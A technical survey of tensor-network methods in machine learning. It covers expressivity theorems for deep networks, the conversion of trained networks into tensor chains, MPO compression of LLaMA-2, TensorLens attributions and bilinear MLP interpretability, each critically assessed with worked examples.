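An exact Shapley value also doesn't explain how the model works. The formula only averages the model's outputs on different inputs, so any two models with the same outputs have the same Shapley values. The counting chain, the version disguised by a change of gauge, and a lookup table with the same million entries would all get identical attributions on every input.

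The Shapley values at a single input do not identify the function. For the model that requires both bits to be 1, each bit has a Shapley value of 3/8 at the input $(1, 1)$. The function $\tfrac{3}{4}(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ has the same output there, the same average and the same two Shapley values. Yet switching off the second bit lowers the first model's output to 0 and the second's only to 1/4. At each input, the Shapley values add up to the output minus its average, so the values at all possible inputs determine the function up to a constant, but not the steps that compute it.

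Despite this objection, the scores are still useful for some purposes. An analyst deciding which part of a log entry to investigate needs to know what affected the output, and exact scores measure this without sampling error. They can also be used to test approximate methods. But someone who wants to know what algorithm the model has learned must look at the tensors.

Stoudenmire and Schwab describe how, in a trained chain in canonical form, the tensors on each side of a chosen point reduce all the pixels on that side to at most $\chi$ learned features. The decision depends only on products of one feature from the left and one from the right. In the counting chain, only a constant and a subtotal cross each link, and a person can read off the algorithm. The MNIST classifier with a bond dimension of 120 has up to 14,400 such products at each point, and its tensors contain up to about 5.6 million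 numbers in total. Every marginal of a generative chain that size can be computed exactly, but a reader could not learn from them what any single feature represents.

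## What have tensor methods proved about depth, width and data?

Tensors can describe a network design before training. The designer fixes the number of layers and their widths, leaves the weights free, and asks which tensors the design can produce. The ranks of those tensors measure how complicated the dependences between inputs can be in that design. This approach has produced theorems on why deep networks can do more than shallow ones, which layers should be wide, and what kind of data suits a network with local connections.

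### Why depth helps

Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, analysed a type of network they call a convolutional arithmetic circuit. It divides the input into $N$ patches, such as small squares of an image, and turns each patch into $M$ numbers. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums, called channels, of the numbers at each position. It then multiplies neighbouring positions together, channel by channel, which is called product pooling. An ordinary convolutional network would take the maximum or average of those positions instead.

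The output is a weighted sum of products, with one number taken from each patch:

$$h(x) = \sum_{d_1 \dots d_N} A_{d_1 \dots d_N}\, f_{d_1}(x_1) \cdots f_{d_N}(x_N).$$

Stoudenmire and Schwab's digit classifier has the same form, with the weight tensor $A$ written as a chain. Here, the network's depth determines how $A$ is decomposed. A network with one hidden layer multiplies all $N$ positions at once, which gives a CP decomposition with one term per channel. A deep network multiplies positions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on for $\log_2 N$ layers. This gives a hierarchical Tucker decomposition, a tree of small tensors.

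Let $r$ be the smaller of $M$ and the number of channels in the first hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues proved that for almost all weights of the deep network, a shallow network needs at least $r^{N/2}$ channels to compute the same function. "Almost all" means the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are exceptions with probability zero.

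Four bits are enough to show the argument. Suppose a function returns 1 if the first two bits agree and the last two bits agree, and 0 otherwise. We encode each bit as $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. A deep network multiplies the vectors of the first two bits entry by entry and adds the two products, which gives 1 if the bits agree. It does the same for the last two bits, then multiplies the results. Now we arrange the 16 possible outputs as a matrix, with rows labelled by bits 1 and 3 and columns by bits 2 and 4:

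$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 4. Each channel of a shallow network multiplies four functions, each of a single bit, and so adds only one outer product to the matrix. The shallow network therefore needs at least four channels. For 64 bits in 32 pairs, it would need $2^{32}$ channels, or more than four billion. The deep network needs two channels in its first hidden layer and one in each later layer.

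The rank grows so quickly because multiplying two separate blocks of inputs also multiplies their ranks. A pair of patches can have rank $r$, four patches $r^2$, eight patches $r^4$, and all $N$ patches $r^{N/2}$. One choice of weights that reaches this rank is enough to show that almost all choices do, because the determinant of the matrix above is a polynomial in the weights, and a polynomial that is nonzero anywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume.

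Using matrix rank also makes it possible to bound how closely a shallow network can approximate a deep one. A tensor with a high CP rank can still have a close approximation with very few terms, as with the sum of twenty bits. For a matrix, the Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest possible error at each rank from the singular values. In the 64-bit example, these are all equal, so a shallow network with a million channels could account for at most 0.02% of the sum of the squared entries. For other weights, most of the singular values may be tiny, and a small shallow network may then do nearly as well as the deep one. The theorem on depth guarantees some error but doesn't give its size.

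The result also holds if the deep network uses the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks normally do. A shallow product network with shared weights is much more limited, because rearranging the patches can't change its output.

### ReLU networks gain less

*Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) explains that theorists focused on product pooling because its links to several branches of mathematics make it easy to analyse. Most convolutional networks in use had ReLUs and max or average pooling. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, extended the method to these networks by replacing each product $ab$ in the decomposition with $\max(a, b, 0)$ for max pooling, or $\max(a, 0) + \max(b, 0)$ for average pooling. The tensor then lists the network's outputs on a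 grid of chosen inputs.

With max pooling, some deep networks still compute functions that a shallow network can reproduce only with exponentially many channels, at least $r^{N/2}$ multiplied by $2/(MN)$. However, it is no longer true that almost all weights give such functions. If the numbers at one position are always close to 1 and those at its neighbour are always close to 0, the maximum always comes from the first position. When this happens throughout the network, the output depends on a single patch, and a shallow network with one channel can reproduce it. This remains true after small changes to the weights, so the weights that give these exceptions occupy a positive volume.

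Cohen and Shashua argue, but do not prove, that such cases become rare as the deep network gets wider. They support the argument with simulations on eight inputs. With average pooling, there are functions that neither the shallow nor the deep network can represent at any width.

They conjectured that product pooling could give a better architecture than ReLUs if someone found an effective way to train it. Their theorems can't confirm or refute this, because the theorems are about which functions a network can represent, not how accurate it becomes in practice.

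### Where to put the width

*Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) treats the weight tensor $A$ as the amplitudes of a quantum state with one particle per patch. If the patches are split into two groups, the entanglement between the groups measures how strongly the network's output can depend on combinations of patches from both.

A convolutional arithmetic circuit can be drawn as a tensor network, in which the size of the index on each line is the number of channels in the corresponding layer. To bound the rank for a given division of the patches into two groups, we find the sets of lines whose removal separates the groups and multiply the index sizes within each set. The smallest product is an upper limit on the rank, and its logarithm is an upper limit on the entanglement entropy. For almost all weights, the rank reaches this limit if all the channel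 numbers are powers of the same integer.

For example, take eight patches and three hidden layers with $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ channels. If we separate the left half from the right half, the limit is

$$\min(r_2,\; r_1,\; r_0^2,\; M^4).$$

A narrow late layer is therefore a bottleneck for dependence between distant patches. If we instead separate the odd patches from the even ones, we have to cut every neighbouring pair, and the limit is $\min(r_0, M)^4$. The late layers don't matter here. (For $N$ patches, the paper prints $r_0^{N/4}$ in this limit where the exponent should be $N/2$. The printed version would give 2 for the four-bit example, whose rank is 4.)

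The same reasoning also gives the result on depth. In a shallow network, all the patches connect to a single tensor, so the number of channels limits the rank however the patches are divided.

Levine and colleagues tested the advice on ordinary convolutional networks with ReLUs and max pooling. They placed MNIST digits at random positions on black 64 × 64 images, shrinking the digits to 8 × 8 pixels for one task and enlarging them to 32 × 32 for the other. They compared two networks with the same number of weights, one with its widest layers at the start and the other with them at the end. As predicted, the network with wide early layers did better on the small digits and worse on the large ones. The difference shrank as both networks grew. The experiment supports the direction of the prediction on one artificial dataset, but the theorem covers only networks with product pooling.

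### Which data suit local connections

Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, measured entanglement in the data instead of the network. For a task with labels $y = \pm 1$ and features encoded as vectors $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, they define the data tensor

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\, y \; x^{(1)} \otimes \cdots \otimes x^{(N)} \right],$$

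where $\otimes$ is the outer product and the average is over the data distribution. Their model is a tree-shaped tensor network, equivalent to a locally connected neural network with a polynomial nonlinearity. Under their assumptions, training it amounts to pointing its weight tensor in the same direction as $D$. They measure success by the distance between the two tensors after scaling both to length one.

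The tree has a natural set of cuts, each separating a block of neighbouring features from the rest. With eight features, the blocks are the two halves, the four quarters and the eight single features. Alexander and colleagues prove that the network can match $D$ closely if the entanglement across all these cuts is low enough, but not if it is too high across any one of them. They describe low entanglement as a necessary and sufficient condition for accurate prediction.

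There is a wide gap between the entropy that guarantees success and the entropy that guarantees failure. Suppose the network has width 1,000, the data have 2,048 features with two components each, and the target distance is 0.1. Success is guaranteed only if the entropy is below about 0.000004 at every cut, while failure is certain only if the entropy across the middle cut is above about 150. If we also know that all singular values after the thousandth are small, an entropy of around $\ln 1000 \approx 7$ can be acceptable.

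Matching the data tensor is also not the same as classifying correctly. Suppose the inputs are sixteen bits, and the label is $+1$ if the last eight repeat the first eight and $-1$ otherwise. Both labels are equally common, and all inputs with the same label are equally likely. Across the middle cut, $D$ has 255 equal singular values, so the entropy is $\ln 255 \approx 5.5$, almost the maximum. A network of width 3 can't get anywhere near it. But if $a$ and $b$ are the two halves read as binary numbers, the function

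$$\tfrac{1}{2} - (a - b)^2$$

has the correct sign for every input, and a tree of width 3 can represent it exactly. High entanglement rules out a close fit to $D$, but not perfect classification.

Alexander and colleagues ran their experiments on three kinds of ordinary network: a convolutional network, a recurrent model called S4, and a model with local self-attention. They took recordings of spoken words with 2,048 features each and swapped randomly chosen pairs of features. As the number of swaps grew, the entanglement rose and the accuracy of all three networks fell. This fits the theory, but swapping features destroys every kind of local structure, so the result doesn't show that entanglement caused the drop in accuracy.

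Rearranging shuffled features is a more demanding test. Minimising the entanglement directly takes too much computation, so the algorithm minimises correlation instead. It splits the features into two halves with as little correlation between them as it can find, then splits each half the same way until only single features remain.

| Network | Accuracy in original order | After random shuffling | After rearrangement |
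|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| S4 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Local self-attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% |

The algorithm clearly outperformed an earlier rearrangement method, but recovered only an eighth to a third of the lost accuracy. Alexander and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining loss comes from properties their theory doesn't cover, such as a sound having the same meaning wherever it occurs in a recording. Rearrangement also helped on three tabular datasets, where features have no natural order, though XGBoost, a standard tree-based method, remained more accurate.

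### How far the theorems reach

| Result | Proved for | Experiments on |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all deep networks need exponential width to be made shallow | Product pooling | None |
| Some deep networks need exponential width to be made shallow | ReLU with max pooling | Simulated ranks of small random networks |
| Layer widths limit entanglement between patches | Product pooling | ReLU with max pooling |
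| Low entanglement in the data allows a close fit | Trees with a polynomial nonlinearity | Convolutional, S4 and local self-attention networks |

None of these theorems covers attention. The experiments with local self-attention are encouraging, but leading language models also connect distant positions in a text. Alexander and colleagues leave non-local connections and text data to future work.

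The theorems also concern only what a network can represent, and training may never find the weights that give the right function. In parity, for example, the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. With uniformly random bits, its data tensor is a single outer product, so the entanglement is zero across every cut and a tree of width 1 can represent it. Yet parity over a large, unknown set of bits is a standard example of a function that gradient descent fails to learn. The paper's bound on the sample size points to the difficulty. For 64 bits, guaranteeing that the training data reveal the data tensor requires more examples than the $2^{64}$ possible inputs.

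### Why this does not describe one trained network

The theory explains well why repeated multiplication makes deep product networks so expressive, and how a narrow layer can limit dependence between distant inputs. These results concern a network's design, so two networks with the same layer widths have the same limits on their ranks, even if one recognises faces and the other digits.

We also can't tell from the rank of a product network's weight tensor whether the network has learned anything. The result on depth holds for almost all weights, so a randomly initialized network has the same exponentially large rank as a typical trained one. Training may shrink most of the singular values, but we can only find out by examining the actual weights.

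In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) place their work in the tradition of using tensor decompositions to study what deep networks can express, but they compare individual trained networks instead of classes of networks. Their method needs the weights of both networks being compared. They also extend the tensor description to transformers by replacing the softmax in attention with a product of two attention patterns.

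## Can an ordinary trained network be rewritten as a tensor network?

If a network has a finite set of possible inputs, its outputs can be listed in a table, and repeated SVDs can turn any such table into a chain of tensors. With hundreds of input variables, however, the table is too large to fill in. Researchers have tried three methods that need less computation, and each preserves something different about the trained network.

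| What they rewrite | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| The whole function, from a sample of its outputs | The outputs, approximately, for inputs like the sampled ones |
| Each weight matrix separately | The sequence of layers and, approximately, the effect of each matrix |
| The computation on a single input | The output for that input, exactly |

### Rebuilding a table from a few rows and columns

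Cross interpolation reconstructs a matrix from some of its own rows and columns. If a matrix $M$ has rank $r$, we can pick $r$ columns $C$ and $r$ rows $R$ so that the entries where they cross form an invertible matrix $P$. Then

$$M = C\,P^{-1}R.$$

The sum of twenty bits is again a good example. Its $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix has rank 2 and entries $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the sums of the first and last ten bits. We pick one row with $a = 0$ and one with $a = 1$, and two columns in the same way. Every other entry follows from these:

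$$\begin{pmatrix} a & a+1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} b \\ b+1 \end{pmatrix} = (1-a)\,b + a\,(b+1) = a + b.$$

So 4,092 entries determine all 1,048,576. Applying the same idea at every link of a chain lets us build the chain from queries.

If the rank is higher than the number of rows and columns we pick, the result is only approximate, and its accuracy depends on which ones we pick. A good choice makes the determinant of $P$ as large as possible in absolute value. Finding the choice with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so programs search greedily, sweeping back and forth along the chain. The search can miss important regions if the function is nearly flat with a few narrow peaks, as trained classifiers often are.

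Sketching instead gets the same information by multiplying the matrix by a narrow random matrix, so each column of the product is a random mixture of the original columns. A few mixtures usually span the same space as all the original columns. But each mixture uses every column, and the number of columns grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

### Querying a network at spliced inputs

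Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García combine the two ideas in *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability*. Their algorithm, TT-RSS, queries the network and needs no access to its weights. The user supplies the network, $N$ sample inputs, a few functions of one variable for representing each input, and a limit on the bond dimension. The samples usually come from the training data or a similar source.

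For position $k$ in the chain, the algorithm joins the beginning of one sample, up to position $k-1$, to the end of another, from position $k+1$. It tries several values at position $k$ and records the network's output for each. Doing this for every pair of the $N$ samples gives up to $N^2$ spliced inputs per value. A dataset could not replace these queries, because it would contain almost none of the spliced inputs.

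The algorithm then mixes the recorded outputs with a random orthogonal matrix, as in sketching, and uses an SVD to decide how many directions to keep. It solves a least-squares problem at each position to find the tensor that fits its neighbours. The algorithm needs only one pass along the chain. With 100 samples, 500 input variables and two values per position, it needs up to about 10 million queries, and this number grows linearly with the number of variables.

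### How much survives the conversion

If the function is a chain of small bond dimension, the algorithm can find it. On random chains with 100 binary inputs and a bond dimension of 10, the median error with 35 samples was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$ times the size of the outputs, as exact as the computer's arithmetic allows.

Neural networks are harder to convert to tensor networks. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, of 500 and 200 neurons, to tell vertical bars from horizontal stripes and to recognise MNIST digits. They converted each network to a chain of tensors with a bond dimension of at most 10, and counted how often the chain and the network classified a test image differently.

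| Task | Pixels | Disagreement, TT-RSS with 100 samples | Disagreement, cross interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars and stripes | 144 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Bars and stripes | 400 | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| Digits | 144 | 20.7% | 84.1% |

On digit images, cross interpolation took about 12 minutes and produced a useless model. TT-RSS took 24 seconds, but its chain was only about 80% accurate, compared with 98% for the network. The chain often picked the same digit as the network but gave very different output values, with a median error on test images 5.5 times the size of the correct outputs. Because the functions chosen for each pixel were 1 and $x$, the chain's output can only change linearly with any one pixel when the others are fixed.

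A more realistic test used speech recordings from the public CommonVoice collection, each reduced to 500 frequency values. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons distinguished women's voices from men's with about 82% accuracy. The algorithm built its chains using only the network's output classes, and they reached 70–75% accuracy. Ten further rounds of training on about 200 recordings raised this to 78–80%, but this training changes the chains, so they are no longer translations of the network.

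With 50 samples, chains with larger bond dimensions were less accurate because errors built up along the chain. Using more samples improved accuracy.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues mainly want a chain that models the data as well as the network does, not one that closely matches the network, and they warn that copying the network's exact values could lead to overfitting. That is reasonable if the goal is to replace the network, but a chain that corrects the network's mistakes is a worse description for someone who wants to understand the network.

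### What could be read from the chain

The paper extracts only one property from a converted chain, and that property comes from physics. The AKLT state describes a row of quantum particles with three basic states each, and physicists already knew that it is a matrix product state with a bond dimension of 2. The algorithm could query the amplitudes of chosen arrangements, and with 12 samples it recovered the state exactly for 100, 200 and 500 particles.

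Pareja Monturiol and colleagues then used the recovered tensors to identify the state's phase of matter. Two symmetries of the state act on the bond index as matrices, and the phase depends on whether multiplying these matrices in the opposite order flips the sign of their product. A calculation gives $-1$ if it does and $+1$ if it doesn't. It correctly gave $-1$ with 6 samples, before the state had been recovered exactly.

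The chain revealed this property, which queries alone would not have shown because no single amplitude reveals it. But the function was a known chain, and the samples came from the known solution. The paper does not test its proposal to do the same with neural networks that represent quantum states, nor does it try to interpret the chains built from the digit and speech classifiers.

The speech experiment used the chain to hide information about the training data. A simple classifier given only the weights of the original networks almost always identified whether most of the training speakers had English or Canadian accents. After conversion to a chain, with random orthogonal matrices inserted at the links, the same attack did no better than chance. The outputs still revealed some of this information, because a change of gauge doesn't affect them. The conversion also removes evidence about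 the training data that an investigator could have found in the original weights.

### Inputs far from the samples

A tensor network can closely match the sampled inputs and still be inaccurate on others. In the test on random chains, errors on the samples were often several orders of magnitude smaller than errors on other inputs, where the median error was 36% with 20 samples. The gap closed only when the algorithm had recovered the original chain exactly.

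A test set drawn from the same source as the samples doesn't solve the problem, because it covers the same small region. For example, suppose a network returns the sum of twenty bits on every input except one, where it returns 1,000. Unless the algorithm queries that input, it builds the same chain as it would for the plain sum. With 10,000 random queries, the chance of finding the exception is about 1%. If the algorithm misses it, even exact calculations on the chain can be wrong about the network. The largest possible output, for instance, would come out as 20 instead of 1,000.

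The 4,092 entries determined the whole table of sums only because we knew its rank was 2. If someone could prove a similar limit on rank for a trained network, a modest number of well-chosen queries would determine its behaviour everywhere. A network with ReLUs comes with no such limit, and good agreement on realistic inputs does not prove one.

### Factoring the weight matrices

Someone with access to the weights can keep a network's structure and rewrite its matrices one by one. The usual format is the matrix product operator (MPO), a chain of tensors that represents a matrix. *CompactifAI* (Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a $216 \times 216$ matrix. Since $216 = 6 \times 6 \times 6$, we can write each row number and each column number with three digits from 0 to 5. The first tensor in the chain takes the first digit of the row number and the first digit of the column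 number, the second tensor takes the second digits, and the third takes the last.

Two SVDs produce the three tensors. With a bond dimension of $\chi$, they hold

$$2 \times 36\chi + 36\chi^2$$

numbers. That is 4,320 for $\chi = 10$, compared with 46,656 in the original matrix. The exact chain can need $\chi = 36$ and would then hold 49,248 numbers, so the method saves nothing without truncation.

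Tomut and colleagues applied this to LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model from 2023. They first measured how sensitive the model was to compressing each layer and found that deeper layers tolerated it better. They then replaced matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers with truncated MPOs, which reduced the model from 7 billion to 2.1 billion parameters. Truncating each matrix separately ignores its effect on the other layers, so they briefly retrained the compressed model on general chat data, a step they call healing. In a second version, they also stored the remaining layers with 4 bits per number.

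| | Original | 4-bit only | MPO | MPO and 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size in memory | 27.1 GB | 3.4 GB | 4.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 46.4 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 44.2 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| Reading (BoolQ) | 79.8 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 76.8 |
| World knowledge (TriviaQA) | 19.0 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.1 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 17.7 |

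The paper describes this as a 93% reduction in memory for a 2–3% loss of accuracy. However, much of the saving comes from using fewer bits, since 4-bit storage alone reduces the model to 3.4 GB. On two of the tests, the loss is also larger than stated. The smallest model scores 4 points lower than the original on common sense and more than 5 points lower on mathematics, where it loses nearly a quarter of its score. Most of the drop in mathematics appeared when the remaining layers were reduced to 4 bits, not when the MPOs replaced the matrices.

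*Multiverse Computing CompactifAI* (2025) evaluated the method on the newer Llama 3.1 8B and also found that it lowered energy use while maintaining accuracy. So there is reasonable evidence that these models' weight matrices contain a lot of redundancy.

### Fewer parameters are not an explanation

Factoring a network's matrices leaves the nonlinear operations between its layers in place, so we still can't combine the layers in advance. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues make the same criticism of layer-by-layer factoring, and it applies no matter how few parameters remain. The compressed LLaMA-2 also has 2.1 billion parameters, far too many for a person to read.

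Before healing, each MPO approximates a known matrix, and the discarded singular values control the error. Healing retrains the factors to improve the model's performance, so this guarantee no longer holds. Explaining the healed factors would explain the compressed model, which may do some things differently from LLaMA-2.

Having fewer parameters doesn't guarantee that a model runs faster. One of the matrices in BERT, an older language model, has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 2.36 million entries. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues calculate that an MPO with a bond dimension of 10 would need only 3,850 numbers, but that applying it to an ordinary vector would take about 2.81 million operations, 19% more than with the original matrix. Tomut and colleagues, however, measured a 25% gain in speed for LLaMA-2 on eight graphics processors. Savings in memory and time differ often enough that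 Tarasov and colleagues define a measure of the gap, and *A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026) combines factoring with custom low-level code to make the compressed model run faster.

### Do the bonds contain features?

Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, suggest another reason to factor the weights, which is to look for features inside a layer. An MPO passes information from the layer's input to its output through bond indices, which define intermediate spaces that the original layer didn't have. The paper proposes treating the factored layer as a stack of smaller steps and searching the spaces between them.

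They extend the idea to sparse autoencoders. A factored encoder could show how a feature is selected, and a tree-shaped decoder could group related features. For example, the features for "red" and "blue" might share a tensor near the top that represents colour, and differ only in the tensors below it. One could train the decoder on examples of red, freeze the top tensors, and then train on other colours.

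This position paper reports no experiments on features in the bonds. The tree of colours is a hypothetical example of what such a decoder could contain. Researchers have trained and examined autoencoders with quadratic features, but those are a different construction. Compression results offer only indirect support. In *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs* (2025), the decomposition helps to identify less relevant neurons and blocks of parameters, so it contains information about which parts of a model matter. This helps in deciding what to delete, but it doesn't tell us what the remaining parts represent.

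There are also two reasons for doubt. The first is gauge freedom. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to treat individual neurons as meaningful units. A bond index is acted on only by the two tensors it joins, so we can rotate its space freely. The canonical form picks out particular directions and orders them by how much they contribute to the matrix, but a direction that contributes a lot need not correspond to a single concept.

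The order of the neurons is a further problem, because it is arbitrary and the bonds depend on it. The $4 \times 4$ identity matrix splits into two $2 \times 2$ identity matrices, so as an MPO it has a bond dimension of 1. Suppose it is the weight matrix leading into four hidden neurons. If we exchange the second and third neurons, together with their outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function, but the matrix becomes

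$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its MPO now needs a bond dimension of 4, the maximum for a matrix of this size split this way. A convincing experiment on bond features would therefore have to show that the features persist when the neurons are reordered, or find an ordering that is better than the others for some independent reason.

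### One linear map for each input

The nonlinear operations that block the other approaches stop being a problem if we consider only one input. Once a transformer has processed a particular text, we know every value inside it and can treat some of them as constants. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write the whole model as a single linear map for that text.

TensorLens fixes three quantities at the values the model computed for a given text. The first is the set of attention weights, which depend on the text and are used to compute each position's weighted sum of information from other positions. The second is the standard deviation by which normalisation divides each position's vector. The third is the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ for each activation function $\phi$ and its input $z$, so TensorLens replaces the function with multiplication by that constant.

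Each component is then linear. Attention mixes positions, while the feed-forward layers mix the entries of the vector at each position, so the combined map needs four indices: an output position, an output entry, an input position and an input entry. If $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ are the frozen attention and feed-forward maps, $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ the frozen normalisations, and $\mathcal{I}$ the identity, which represents the connections that skip a layer, then one block of the transformer is

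$$\mathcal{T} = \mathcal{L}_2\,(\mathcal{M} + \mathcal{I})\,\mathcal{L}_1\,(\mathcal{A} + \mathcal{I}).$$

(Many models place the normalisation earlier, which changes the order of the factors.) Multiplying the blocks together gives a fourth-order tensor for the whole model. With the constant bias terms included, this tensor reproduces the model's output on this input exactly.

For a text of 128 tokens and vectors of length 768, the tensor has about 9.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues usually compute only the part for a single output position, which is 128 times smaller, and reduce it to one score for each input position. Their experiments used models with up to around a billion parameters.

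### How well the frozen tensor works

The main experiment tests whether the scores identify the inputs that matter. Atad and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words or image patches first, up to 30% of the input, and measured how much the model's final representation changed. A larger change means the scores found more influential inputs. They compared the tensor with eight ways of combining attention weights across the model.

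| Model | Best tensor score | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base (images) | over 0.82 | below 0.6 |
| BERT-Base | over 0.158 | below 0.09 |
| ModernBERT-Base | 0.112 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 270M, trained to classify sentiment | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Pico 570M | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.892 | 0.934 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable. The tensor does clearly best on the models that classify images or text. On the last three models, which predict the next token, a plain average of suitably weighted attention maps does as well or better. Atad and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction depends mostly on nearby words, which would make the test less informative. Still, the result is weakest for the kind of model that most people now use. The tests also left out the bias terms, so the tensor tested did not reproduce the model's output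 exactly.

In a second experiment, Atad and colleagues tested whether the tensor from one input is useful on another. For each relation, such as that between a profession and its workplace, they averaged the tensors from three examples and applied the result to new ones, to see if it would turn "teacher" into "school" as Pythia-1B does. On most relations, the averaged tensor matched the model more often than a linear method that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2024. On some others, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to random guessing. The comparison slightly favours the tensor, because the older method was designed for a model's intermediate activations but was applied here to the input embeddings.

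### What changes with every input

The frozen tensor can be a poor approximation even close to the original input. For ReLU, the constant $\phi(z)/z$ equals the slope of the function, but for smoother activation functions it doesn't. GELU, a common choice in transformers, turns 1 into 0.841. If $z$ rises to 1.1, the true output rises by 0.109, while the frozen version's output rises by 0.084.

Atad and colleagues prove a limit on the error when the input $X$ changes by $\epsilon$. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the model and $\mathcal{T}_X$ the tensor frozen at $X$, the error is at most

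$$\lVert \mathcal{T}_X \rVert\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert + \lVert \mathcal{F}(X + \epsilon) - \mathcal{F}(X) \rVert.$$

This is a weak guarantee. Assuming that the output stays the same would give an error equal to the second term alone, so the bound can't show that the tensor predicts the effect of a change better than that assumption does.

Freezing also affects which inputs the output is attributed to. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs and the frozen factor is $x_2 = 5$. The linear map is then $5x_1$, which attributes the whole output to $x_1$, although setting $x_2$ to 0 would also make the output 0. In a transformer, a word can matter because it makes the model attend to another word. The tensor includes the information from that other word, but not the first word's influence on the attention weights.

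Above all, the tensor leaves out the rule that selects it. For a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the frozen map is either $x_1 - x_2$ or 0, and neither contains the comparison that determines which one applies. A collection of such maps, however large, only shows what the unit did on the inputs someone tried. A unit that multiplied two weighted sums instead would not need freezing, because a single tensor describes it for every input.

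## How can a bilinear layer be read from its weights?

About two thirds of a transformer's parameters belong to its feed-forward layers, also known as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Early mathematical work on transformer circuits left these layers out, because their activation functions made the equations intractable. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested using bilinear layers instead. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, such a layer computes

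$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

Sharkey treats both ReLU and bilinear layers as a linear map whose outputs are each multiplied by a factor. In a ReLU layer, the factors are the 0s and 1s that TensorLens has to freeze for each input. In a bilinear layer, they are the entries of $Vx$, which are a linear function of the input, so the weights describe them completely.

Features therefore interact only in pairs. If the input is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $a_i$, the layer's output is

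$$g(x) = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \, (W d_i) \odot (V d_j).$$

With 1,000 features there are 500,500 pairs, counting each feature paired with itself. Each pair has a fixed effect that we can study separately, whereas in a ReLU layer the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. Sharkey hoped that bilinear layers would help even if a large model represents far more features than anyone could list, since we might understand the rule that builds the features without examining each one. Sharkey's note contains no experiments.

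### One matrix for each output direction

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned the idea into a working method. Their layer has a third matrix, $P$, which maps the products to the output:

$$y = P\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big).$$

Written out, one entry of the output is

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\, x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_a P_{ka} W_{ai} V_{aj},$$

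where $a$ runs over the products, or hidden units. The third-order tensor $B$ is the bilinear tensor. The formula for it is a CP decomposition with one term for each hidden unit, so the trained weights already form a tensor network and there is nothing to fit.

With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, $B$ has about 134 million entries. To get something smaller, Pearce and colleagues choose one output direction $u$ at a time, such as the direction that raises the score for the digit 3. Contracting $u$ with the output index of $B$ gives the interaction matrix

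$$Q_{ij} = \sum_k u_k B_{kij}, \qquad u \cdot y = x^{\top} Q\, x.$$

The entries $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$ both multiply $x_1 x_2$, so only their sum affects the output. If they are 3 and 1, we can replace both with 2 without changing the output. Doing this for every pair replaces $Q$ with the symmetric matrix $\tfrac12(Q + Q^{\top})$. The part we drop, $\tfrac12(Q - Q^{\top})$, contributes zero for every input.

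A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length one. In terms of these,

$$u \cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each term measures how far the input points along one eigenvector, squares the result, and adds or subtracts it in proportion to the eigenvalue. There are no cross terms, so each eigenvector contributes separately.

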